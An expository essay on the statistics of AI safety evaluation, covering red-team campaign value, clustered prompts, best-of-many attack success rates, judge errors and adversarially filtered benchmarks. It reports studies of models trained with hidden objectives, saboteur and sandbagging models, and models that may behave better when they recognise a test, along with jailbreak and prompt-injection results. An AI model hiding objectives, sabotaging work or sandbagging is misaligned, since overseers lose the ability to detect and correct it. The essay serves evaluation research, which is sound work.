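The first campaign is worth slightly more than the 300 random conversations. The second is just as likely to break an unsafe system, but it is nearly as likely to break an acceptable one, and no outcome lowers the probability that the system is unsafe below the 9% needed for release. When *q₁* is 0.9, a campaign's value falls to zero once *q₀* reaches 0.75.

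Repeating the second campaign helps very little. Kaur calculates that five independent repetitions, all clean, give 2.92 bits, which would be enough for release. But an acceptable system passes all five less than once in 10,000. The developer can do slightly better by releasing whenever at least three of the five are clean, which makes the five campaigns together worth about 0.04.

In the third campaign, the team rarely finds a failure, and almost never finds one in an acceptable system. A failure is therefore almost conclusive evidence that the system is unsafe, but the campaign has no value to this developer, who was going to delay anyway. If the prior probability of "unsafe" were 5%, the developer would release by default, a failure would stop the release, and the same campaign would be worth about 1.5. This kind of campaign is useful to a developer who is already inclined to release,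 even though finding no failure does little to show that a system is safe.

Kaur chose the rates 0.9, 0.1 and 0.85 as illustrations, not as estimates for any real red team. There is some reason to think that *q₀* is often high. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI's experts have found a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides the safeguards for a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. If an expert team always succeeds eventually, both rates are close to 1, and finding a jailbreak is almost no evidence about which system is safer.

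The effort involved is more informative. AISI also found a fortyfold difference in the expert time needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of its researchers, the times are about ten minutes for the earlier model and over seven hours for the later one. A red team with a one-hour limit would have broken one and not the other. So an evaluator can sometimes widen the gap between *q₁* and *q₀* by giving the red team less time. (The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier model, which fell to an attack that was already public.)

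Developers often publish only an attack success rate, which at best estimates one of the two rates. The attack success rate also depends on choices like whether to count the best of many attempts, so *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when it can count as a measurement of safety.

### Prompts, families and campaigns

The formulas use the number of independent trials, which is easy to overcount. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one independent trial.

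Suppose an expert has a 0.9 probability of breaking an unsafe system with a hundred prompts. If the prompts were independent, a second hundred would reduce the probability of a clean result from 0.1 to 0.01. But if the expert's failures usually happen because the right idea never comes up, the second hundred prompts will mostly be variations on the same wrong ideas, and the probability will stay close to 0.1. A longer campaign can still have a higher elicitation rate than a short one, but the evaluator has to measure that rate for the campaign as a whole. To repeat the campaign independently, the evaluator has to start again with a different operator or random seed and share nothing from the first attempt.

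Fixed lists of prompts have a milder form of the problem because they contain families of similar prompts. Kaur's correction for families divides by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. The design effect is the factor by which the families increase the variance of an estimate. Confidence intervals widen by its square root, so a design effect of 1.5 makes them about 22% wider.

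The design effect can be much larger than 1.5. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, has families of about 45 questions generated from the same rule, and models tend to get a whole family right or wrong. The correlation within a family is about 0.9 and the design effect is about 40, so the benchmark provides only as much information as roughly 130 independent questions would. The margin of error grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, which is too wide to separate the three leading models.

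The best evidence for safety tests comes from the Alan Turing Institute. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) note that people who write adversarial tests often build prompts iteratively around a known vulnerability. Using a model that groups prompts by meaning, they find that the usual methods can overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At the top of that range, the developer's 300 conversations would count as about 54 independent ones, fewer than the 102 needed, so the test would have no value.

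When a test finds no failures, Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate, to dividing by the design effect. Under this model, with families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the probability that an unsafe system passes the 300-conversation test rises from 0.049 to about 0.12, and the value of the test falls from 4.95 to about 4.05. The test therefore keeps most of its value despite this much clustering.

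Several responses sampled from one prompt also form a family. In Kaur's example, Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. If each prompt counts as one trial, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't publish how many of these were harmful. The rate per response is the one that matters for release, because users receive responses, and nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

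### Control models

An evaluator can't learn *q₁* from a campaign that found nothing, for the same reason that nobody could tell the two debug testers apart by their clean reports. The evaluator needs to give the red team a model known to have the fault, as a control, and count how often the team finds the fault. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate.

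CSET suggests that red-teamers might always include an unguarded version of the model as a control. This would show whether the team is competent, but its success rate on the control would overestimate *q₁*, because a model with no guardrails is easier to break than one with a single gap in them. The rate would also be too high if the real model, unlike the control, behaves better when it recognises a test.

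*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes an early exercise in which four teams investigated a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. Three of the teams found it. Counting each team as one trial gives an estimate of 75% for *q₁*, but with only four trials, a true rate as low as 25% is compatible with the result.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides far more data. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden faults, such as deferring to users who are wrong or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained the models not to admit to them. A language model acting as auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the fault in each run. It guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool. Averaged over all tools,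 the success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers had trained the fault into the model.

The value of *q₁* alone limits what a clean result can show. Because 1 − q₀ is at most 1, a clean result multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by at least 1 − q₁. The developer in the release example needs a factor of 0.4 or lower, so the procedure must find at least 60% of faults. If we count a run that misses the fault as a clean result, even the best AuditBench tool finds slightly too few faults on average to reach that factor, however rarely it raises false alarms.

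Running the audit many times may not solve this, because some faults are much harder to find than others. Using ordinary chat, the auditor identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but on one type of model it identified a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Suppose half of all faults have a 70% chance of being found in each run and the other half have a 1% chance, for an average of 35.5%. If every fault had a 35.5% chance, ten independent runs would all miss a fault about 1% of the time. With the mixture, they would all miss it 45% of the time, because the hard faults still have only a 1% chance in each run. Changing the auditor's tools helps more here than repeating the audit. With each of several other tools, the auditor found the bias against regulation in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

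AuditBench doesn't provide a value for *q₀*, because every model in it has a planted fault. Measuring *q₀* requires models without a fault, and it is harder to be sure that a model is acceptable than that it is faulty. Sheshadri and colleagues mention that their base model may have had quirks they didn't plant.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included fault-free models when they tested Anthropic's own audit. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two benign ones. A human auditor, working from about 2,100 automatically generated transcripts, classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging across transcripts obscured the evidence in individual ones.

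Five models are too few to estimate either rate precisely. Finding three faults out of three is compatible with a *q₁* as low as 37%, and raising no false alarms in two attempts is compatible with a *q₀* as high as 78% (these are separate 95% limits). A campaign with those rates would be worthless to the developer. To show with 95% confidence that *q₁* is at least 0.9, a red team would have to find the fault in 29 out of 29 control models. To show with the same confidence that *q₀* is at most 0.1, it would have to raise no false alarms on another 29 fault-free models.

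An evaluator also cannot assume that false alarms are rare. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave testers five models, some designed to hide their abilities and others to look suspicious without doing so. In the first phase, the testers flagged all three benign models and missed one of the faulty ones.

### Whether a system can fail and how often it does

In the cases so far, even an acceptable system fails sometimes, only less often than an unacceptable one. This suits a chatbot that occasionally gives bad advice, where the developer can tolerate a low failure rate. But if the question is whether a model can give working instructions for a biological weapon, one real example may settle it, because an attacker who has found a prompt that works can use it again.

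How much evidence a single failure provides depends heavily on this choice. With a twofold difference in failure rates, one failure provides at most one bit, however rare failures are. With a tenfold difference, the limit is 3.3 bits, and the crossing rate for 520 prompts rises from 0.13% to about 0.25%. If the acceptable system cannot fail at all, the only doubt is whether the failure was real. Kaur gives the likelihood ratio of a reproduced failure as 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure reports a failure from a system incapable of it. If ε is 1%, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds by 100.

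Kaur adds that a clean result is then almost no evidence, however many prompts were used. This is too strong as a general claim. If a system that can fail does so on 1% of prompts, 520 clean prompts cut the odds that the system can fail by a factor of about 190. Kaur's claim holds when failures are extremely rare relative to the number of prompts, or when no prompt in the test could have triggered one. It is therefore reasonable to treat a reproduced failure as nearly decisive evidence that a system *can* fail, but as weak evidence of how often it does. Kaur warns against comparing the two likelihood ratios as if they measured the same thing.

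The error rate ε can be much higher than 1%. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of automated security testing, describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successful jailbreaks. Most were refusals that the scoring program had counted as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase. The review estimates that simple scorers like this flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless responses, so a single flag only triples the odds that an attack worked. If 1% of attacks work, about 3% of the flagged ones are real successes.

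A scorer like that also ruins *q₀*. If its errors were independent, ten attempts on a system that never fails would produce at least one false report about 97% of the time. Reproducing the failure with the same prompt and the same scorer doesn't help much, because the scorer may make the same mistake again. Somebody has to read the output, or at least use a scorer that makes different mistakes.

Even a confirmed failure, like a bug that a fuzzer finds, doesn't show how often users will run into it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. It describes the prompts as written to provoke failures rather than collected from everyday activity.

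The gap Kaur found between benchmark prompts and real queries was about threefold in both wording and meaning. AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so an evaluator can't assume that using both covers most of what users send.

These figures don't show how much the mismatch matters. Two prompts can differ in wording and topic and still cause failures equally often, and similarity scores don't show which kinds of prompt trigger failures. An evaluator would need a large collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with misuse instead of ordinary use. Kaur knows of no public collection and thinks building one should take priority over expanding the existing benchmarks.

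## Attack success rates that count the best of many attempts

Gray Swan, a security firm, tested how well Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a webpage. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. All three figures are attack success rates. An attack success rate is usually the share of attack goals, such as getting the model to write a phishing email, that the tester achieved under some rule for counting attempts, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. The most common rule counts a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds, no matter how many failed first.

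A tester can therefore raise the attack success rate by making more attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper by Alexandra Chouldechova, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft Research, identifies when it makes sense to compare two of these rates.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with an example from medical trials. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survived for two years, and 40% of patients on the old drug survived for three. These figures don't show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part, because they estimate different quantities. Statisticians call the quantity that a figure is meant to estimate its estimand.

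A probabilistic threat model can define what an attack success rate estimates. It specifies which responses count as undesirable, how often attackers pursue each goal, and what resources, information and constraints the attackers have. The tester also needs an aggregation rule, which turns the results of several attempts into one verdict per goal. In the test, a judge (a person or, more often, a program) stands in for the definition of an undesirable response, and a list of prompts stands in for the distribution of goals.

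Two rates are comparable if their estimands are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its estimand. Confidence intervals don't show whether either condition holds, because they only describe the random variation around whatever the test measured.

The argument doesn't apply to red teams that are looking for examples of bad behaviour rather than measuring how common it is. An earlier workshop version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024), made the broader claim that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later paper's conditions are more useful, since a developer choosing between two versions of a model has to compare them somehow.

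### One response against 392

The paper's central case is a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from 2023. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established method, GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

Generation Exploitation had 392 responses per goal, eight under each of 49 decoding settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its words. A scoring program picked the most promising response, and the goal counted as achieved if the judge accepted that response. GCG had one response per goal.

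If each response independently has a probability *p* of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in *K* responses is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If *p* is 1% and *K* is 392, this is 98%. So the 0.89 could come from a method that rarely works on a single attempt. The scoring program sometimes picks the wrong response, but this lowered the rate only modestly when Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment. They don't claim that GCG is the better method. GCG builds its prompt over 500 steps, and they suggest that a fairer comparison would have tried 392 of the intermediate prompts and counted GCG as successful if any of them worked.

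They also took 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under every decoding setting, to see whether the settings made the model more vulnerable. The success rate for single responses stayed around 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (the most random settings). The rate for the best of 49 rose steadily with temperature. At low temperatures the model gives nearly the same response every time, so repeated attempts add little. At higher temperatures some prompts become less likely to succeed, but more prompts have at least a small chance, and many of those succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

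Repeated attempts can also make an elaborate attack look better than it is. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, each given about 50 attempts per goal, with a baseline of unaltered prompts given one attempt each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline scored 0.31 and the best jailbreak 0.88. Most of the other jailbreaks scored below 0.6. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered prompts 50 attempts as well, at a temperature of 2.0, the baseline rose to 0.83. The two studies used different judges and a temperature of 2.0 is unusually high, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable. The models are also old, and current ones may resist resampling much better. Even so, a jailbreak that gets 50 attempts should be compared with a baseline that also gets 50.

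### Two systems with the same failure rate per attempt

The best-of-many rate depends on how failures are spread over the prompts, which the single-attempt rate doesn't show. Suppose a tester runs two systems on 100 prompts. System A fails 1% of the time on every prompt. System B always fails on one prompt and never on the other 99. Both fail on 1% of single attempts.

| Attempts per prompt | System A | System B |
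|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 1% |
| 392 | 98% | 1% |

The single-attempt rate is the right one for a developer who cares about ordinary users, as long as the prompts resemble what users send. If users send a million requests spread evenly over the 100 prompts, each system fails about 10,000 times. A developer worried about a persistent attacker needs the best-of-*K* rate, with *K* set to the number of attempts the attacker can make. An attacker who picks one of the 100 goals at random and makes up to 392 attempts will almost certainly succeed against System A and almost certainly fail against System B.

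Counting the best of many attempts assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. An attacker who wants working code can run each attempt to see whether it works, but one who gets 392 different answers to a question they can't check may be no better off than after the first.

The two systems also need different fixes. Blocking an account after ten attempts at the same goal would cut the attacker's chance against System A from 98% to 9.6%, provided the attacker can't open more accounts. Blocking would not help System B, where the developer should fix the one bad prompt.

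If every scenario in the Gray Swan test had the same 4.7% chance of success, and attempts were independent, ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time and 100 attempts 99% of the time. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63%, so either some scenarios are much harder than others or repeated attempts tend to fail together. The 4.7% alone is not enough to calculate the 63%, but a forecast is possible with separate estimates for each scenario.

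Rankings can also change with the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The one that did worse with a single attempt had overtaken the other by the 15th.

Attack success rates based on different numbers of attempts can still be compared if the difference works against the conclusion. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results in which attackers succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 2.0% of the time with 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5. Opus 5's single-attempt rate can't exceed its 15-attempt rate on the same test, so it must be lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

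Readers can make such checks only if developers say how they counted. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's safety document for Opus 4.8 gave prompt-injection rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, while OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gave a single score.

A test that allows too many attempts can be useless for deciding whether to release a system, as can a red-team exercise with no time limit. If an unsafe system fails on 1% of attempts at a goal and an acceptable one fails on 0.1%, each has a more than 99% chance of failing at least once in 5,000 attempts.

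Attackers can also vary the settings of an attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one attack on Mistral-7B, a small open model, under 36 settings. The attack achieved 81% of its goals under the best setting, 16% under the average setting, and 100% when success under any setting counted. They recommend publishing all three figures. The 81% applies to an attacker who already knows the best setting, the 16% to one who picks a setting at random, and the 100% to one who tries them all. Trying them all also takes 36 attempts, so some of the increase from 81% to 100% may come from repetition alone.

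### Prompts that are not harmful

Two attack success rates that count attempts in the same way may still not measure safety. Chu and colleagues reported a rate of 0.31 for unaltered prompts on Llama 2 7B Chat, which is suspiciously high for a model with a reputation for refusing too much. This baseline reached 0.8 to 0.94 on other models and in some categories of prompt.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 prompts and found that many were not harmful. One prompt in the adult content category was about how adult content creators manage their online presence. They also checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one would clearly break the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be allowed. Several are questions about whether the model *can* do something the policy forbids,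 and don't include the details it would need to do it. Llama 3 refused the one prompt that was a clear violation. These ten prompts can't support Chu and colleagues' conclusion that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on political activities despite OpenAI's explicit ban.

Harmless prompts also make safe and unsafe systems harder to tell apart. Suppose an acceptable system complies with 5% of harmful requests and an unsafe one with 25%. If half the prompts in a test are harmless and both systems answer all of those, the reported rates are 52.5% and 62.5%. The ratio between the two systems' rates falls from 5 to about 1.2. A system that refuses harmless questions would look safer than either.

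Comparisons between categories of harm have a related problem. If a model fails more often on adult content than on crime, the adult content prompts may just be easier to get past the model. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Comparing categories would be meaningful if each set of prompts were a sample of the harmful requests that real users send in that category, but most sets are not.

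### Judges that make different mistakes on different systems

The remaining distortion comes from the judge. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the expected reported rate is:

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 0.5. A judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, but its labels give a rate of 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. These figures imply that it correctly identifies 76% of successes and mislabels 16% of failures as successes for the first system, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. So a judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still produce different success rates for them when their true rates are the same.

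An evaluator who knows both error rates can undo the bias by solving the formula for α:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, both 0.5. The evaluator has to estimate the error rates separately for each system by having people label a sample of its responses. Few jailbreaking studies do this, although there are known cases where it would matter. For example, two judges often labeled a distinctive kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models.

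The errors can also differ between attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases gave it a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight, but a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

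A judge's false alarms also add up over repeated attempts, as they did for the simple scorers in the previous section. Even if a judge wrongly flags only 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, a system that never fails will score 39.5% over 50 attempts and 98% over 392. System A, which actually fails 1% of the time, gets the same scores.

Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. With one response per request, all three of their judges reported no successes. With 100 responses per request, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, the judge that looks for refusal phrases reported a success rate of 100%, the trained classifier 80%, and the language-model judge 50%. One of the researchers read the responses and informally estimated the rate at about 42%. Repetition therefore seems to have exposed real failures, but by that estimate more than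 half of the successes counted by the refusal-phrase judge were false.

The largest check against human labels is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which covers 6,642 responses from four open models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, commonly used judges often did little better than chance. Their accuracy also depended on the combination of model and attack. On unaltered requests, one judge correctly labeled 45% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

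These accuracy figures also come from selected cases. To save labelling effort, the researchers had people label only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This excludes most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges would be more accurate on a random sample of responses. But a best-of-many score depends on the flagged responses, so the judges' poor accuracy on them matters.

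The researchers correct for false alarms by multiplying each attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In one of their comparisons, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling fell from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction is rough because it ignores successes that the judge missed. It can also lower the rate too much when a goal has several flagged responses, since only one of them has to be harmful for the attack to succeed.

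When there are few goals, people can check the flagged responses themselves. A test with 100 goals and 392 attempts at each produces 39,200 responses, but a reviewer only has to read the flagged ones for each goal until they find a real success. The share of goals with a confirmed success is then a lower limit on the best-of-392 rate for those goals, because the judge may have missed some successes.

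## Test sets filtered to defeat existing models

When nearly every model gets nearly every question in a test right, the test no longer distinguishes between them. Designers often respond by trying new questions on existing models and keeping only the ones those models get wrong. Researchers call this adversarial filtering.

In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Yixin Nie and colleagues had people write examples that would fool a language model but not another person. The task was natural language inference, or deciding whether one statement follows from another. The researchers ran three rounds and, before each new one, trained a model on the examples collected so far, so the writers had to find new weaknesses. Dynabench, a platform that Facebook AI launched in September 2020, turned this into a continuing process.

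### What the filter does to the scores

Suppose a designer has 1,000 questions and uses one model to screen them. The model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 500 easy questions and a 10% chance for each of 500 hard ones, so it scores about 50% on the full set. The designer runs the model once and keeps the questions it gets wrong, about 50 easy ones and 450 hard ones.

If the same model takes the filtered test, it should get about 45 of the 50 and 45 of the 450 right, for a total of 90 out of 500, or 18%.

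Now suppose a new model also scores 50% on the full set, but its failures are statistically independent of the screening model's. Knowing that the screening model failed a question then doesn't help predict whether the new model will fail it, so the new model scores about 50% on the filtered test.

| | All 1,000 questions | The 500 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Screening model, first run | 50% | 0% |
| Screening model, retest | 50% | 18% |
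| Equally good newcomer | 50% | 50% |
| Worse newcomer | 30% | 30% |

The absolute scores mean little, because the designer could have made the screening model's score almost anything by changing the filter. The comparison is also unfair to the screening model. A developer who chose between models by their filtered scores would prefer the newcomer in the last row, even though it scores 20 points lower on the full set.

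These newcomers are an extreme case, because real models tend to find the same questions hard. If the equally good newcomer had the same strengths as the screening model on half of the questions and unrelated strengths on the rest, it would score about 34%.

The screening model's rise from 0% to 18% is regression to the mean. The designer kept only questions the model got wrong, and some of those errors were due to chance, so the model gets some of the questions right when it is run again. Comparing a new model's score with the 0% overstates the improvement by 18 points, because the old model also scores 18% on a second run.

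This effect can be much larger in safety tests. Suppose a chatbot fails 1% of the time on every prompt, and its developer collects the prompts on which it failed. If the developer runs the unchanged chatbot on those prompts again, its failure rate drops from 100% to 1%. OpenAI also selected its Challenging Prompts based on past failures, so an improvement on them may partly reflect this effect.

Running the screening model twice and keeping only the questions it fails both times reduces regression to the mean, because luck plays a smaller part in which questions are kept. It also makes the comparison with other models more unfair. The filter then keeps 410 questions, and the screening model scores about 11% on a retest. The equally good new model still scores 50%, so the gap between them grows from 32 points to 39.

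### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a data company, released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 experts competing for a share of $500,000 in prizes wrote its 2,500 questions, which cover over a hundred subjects.

Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before submitting it, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. If a question had an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

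They then tested eight models on the finished exam:

| Model | Used for screening? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | no | 8.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort (text questions only) | no | 13.4% |

Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design, and that the models used to screen questions still score above zero because models answer inconsistently. They chose to keep questions that a model got right the second time. They also warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

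The warning is justified. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options each, so a program that guessed on those and left the rest blank would average at most 4.8%. The first four models in the table scored lower because the filter had removed most of the multiple-choice questions they could answer, not because they know less than a random guesser.

It is harder to tell how much the filter penalised the screening models relative to the others. o1 beat two models not used in the screening, and its 7.8% on text questions was only slightly below DeepSeek-R1's 8.5%. But nobody can calculate the penalty without knowing how these models would have done on the unfiltered submissions.

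Later models have scored far higher, and Phan and colleagues already thought it plausible that one would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Regression to the mean can explain only the first few points of such a rise. The screening models went from close to zero to between 2.7% and 8.0% without any improvement, which gives a rough idea of what luck contributes. A later model may also gain by making different mistakes from the screening models. However, the models outside the screen had that advantage too, and none of them scored above 13.4% in early 2025. Most of the climb to 50% would therefore have to come from something else, such as real improvement or exposure to the published questions during training. (The organisers kept a private set of questions to check for the latter.)

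### Are filtered tests fair?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that adversarial filtering rewards models for being different from the screening model instead of better than it. A model can top the leaderboard by making fewer mistakes than the screening model, or just by making different ones, since the test contains few questions that would expose them. A developer could do this deliberately by avoiding all the data the screening model learned from.

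Their other main objection is that filtering removes the test cases for skills that a task requires but the screening model has already mastered. A new model could then lack one of those skills without losing any points.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues tested how much the choice of screening model matters by filtering four datasets with each of 18 language models. Their algorithm trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the questions and removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right.

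Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on one of the unfiltered datasets. After the researchers filtered it with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Almost every model fell in the rankings, usually by several places, when the researchers used it as the filter, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter.

Phang and colleagues point out that some of this reshuffling may be noise. When all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few questions can change their order. But noise doesn't explain why the screening model kept falling. Phang and colleagues also found signs of the same penalty in Adversarial NLI. The model used to screen its last two rounds scored well below chance on them, while most other models scored at about chance.

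Defenders of filtering reply that a saturated test can't rank models either. Bowman and Dahl agree that this is a problem. They compare an improvement from 80% to 81% with one from 98% to 98.1%, each of which removes a twentieth of the remaining errors. They say detecting the smaller one takes a hundred times as much data. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives about 12 times as much, but even that is more than most designers can collect. Bowman and Dahl would prefer larger, harder and better-checked tests, with adversarial contests held alongside them.

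The best recent evidence for the defenders comes from *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images. Its designers cut a pool of 23,250 questions to 7,262 by removing saturated questions and ones that models could answer without really using the image. They then ran 27 models on both versions. The average score was 20.3 points lower on the filtered version, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 and the top three models stayed the same. The gap between the five best and five worst models widened from 26.9 points to 32.3.

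The filtered set widens the gap between models but separates them less reliably than the full pool does. It has less than a third of the questions, so the random error in each score is about 1.8 times as large, while the gap is only 1.2 times as large. It does separate the models better per question, which matters when each run is expensive. A correlation of 0.98 is easier to reach when the models range from very good to poor, so it is less reassuring for someone choosing between two close competitors.

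Unlike MMGist, *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) targets the mistakes of a few named models, and it measures the resulting penalty. Linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, with or without a grammatical error. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five models misjudged it, one each from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect judgment), the best model scored 0.36.

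For each company, the researchers then rescored every model on the sentences whose selection had not depended on that company's screening model. Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the rest of the field, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each. These are big changes on a test where the top score is 0.36. Google's models gained only 0.02 and OpenAI's lost 0.01, so the penalty can differ greatly between companies even when each contributed one screening model. Two newer xAI models scored lower because an older xAI model was in the screen, although the linguists had never tried their sentences on the newer ones.

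Filtering can instead favor the models used for it, if designers keep the questions those models handle well. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, keeps harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer. This could make those families look safer than others. Its designers found no systematic advantage, but they compared the five families with only three outside models, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

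### Faulty questions

A model also "fails" a question if the answer key is wrong. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and the screening model answers the other 950 correctly 90% of the time. The filter keeps about 95 sound questions and nearly all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 34%. If the model were right 99% of the time, the share would be about 84%. Filtering therefore needs more human checking as models improve.

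Phang and colleagues saw something similar in two datasets that five people had labelled. The stronger the screening model, the less those people agreed about the examples that remained. The researchers couldn't tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. After auditing and revising the questions, the organisers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. Phan and colleagues argue that this is normal for questions at this level, and some of the dissenting experts will have been wrong. Even so, small differences between models that score above 80% are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

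Paying people to defeat models adds to the problem. The M-GATE linguists were paid only for sentences that fooled the panel, which gave them a reason to submit doubtful ones. Two other linguists checked each sentence without knowing which models it had fooled, and they rejected about one in six.

### Remedies

Phang and colleagues suggest screening with a varied group of models. Suppose the designer of the 1,000 questions screens with two models that have unrelated strengths and keeps only the questions that both fail. About 250 remain, and each screening model scores 18% on them, so the comparison between those two is fair. But an equally good third model with unrelated strengths still scores 50%. Screening with more models therefore makes comparisons fair among those models, but doesn't make their comparison with new models any fairer.

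The designer could instead screen test cases with models that nobody intends to compare. Burkert and colleagues left flagship models out of their panel for this reason. The xAI results show that leaving out only the exact models under comparison isn't enough, because related models may make the same mistakes.

An outside model may also be too weak to find the flaws the designer wants to remove. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) examines a set of legal multiple-choice questions whose designers tried to remove any that a model could answer from the options alone. They filtered the set with Claude Haiku 4.5 until it scored 20.4%, below chance, when shown only the options. The strongest of the 13 models in the study could still exploit the options as well as it could before the filtering.

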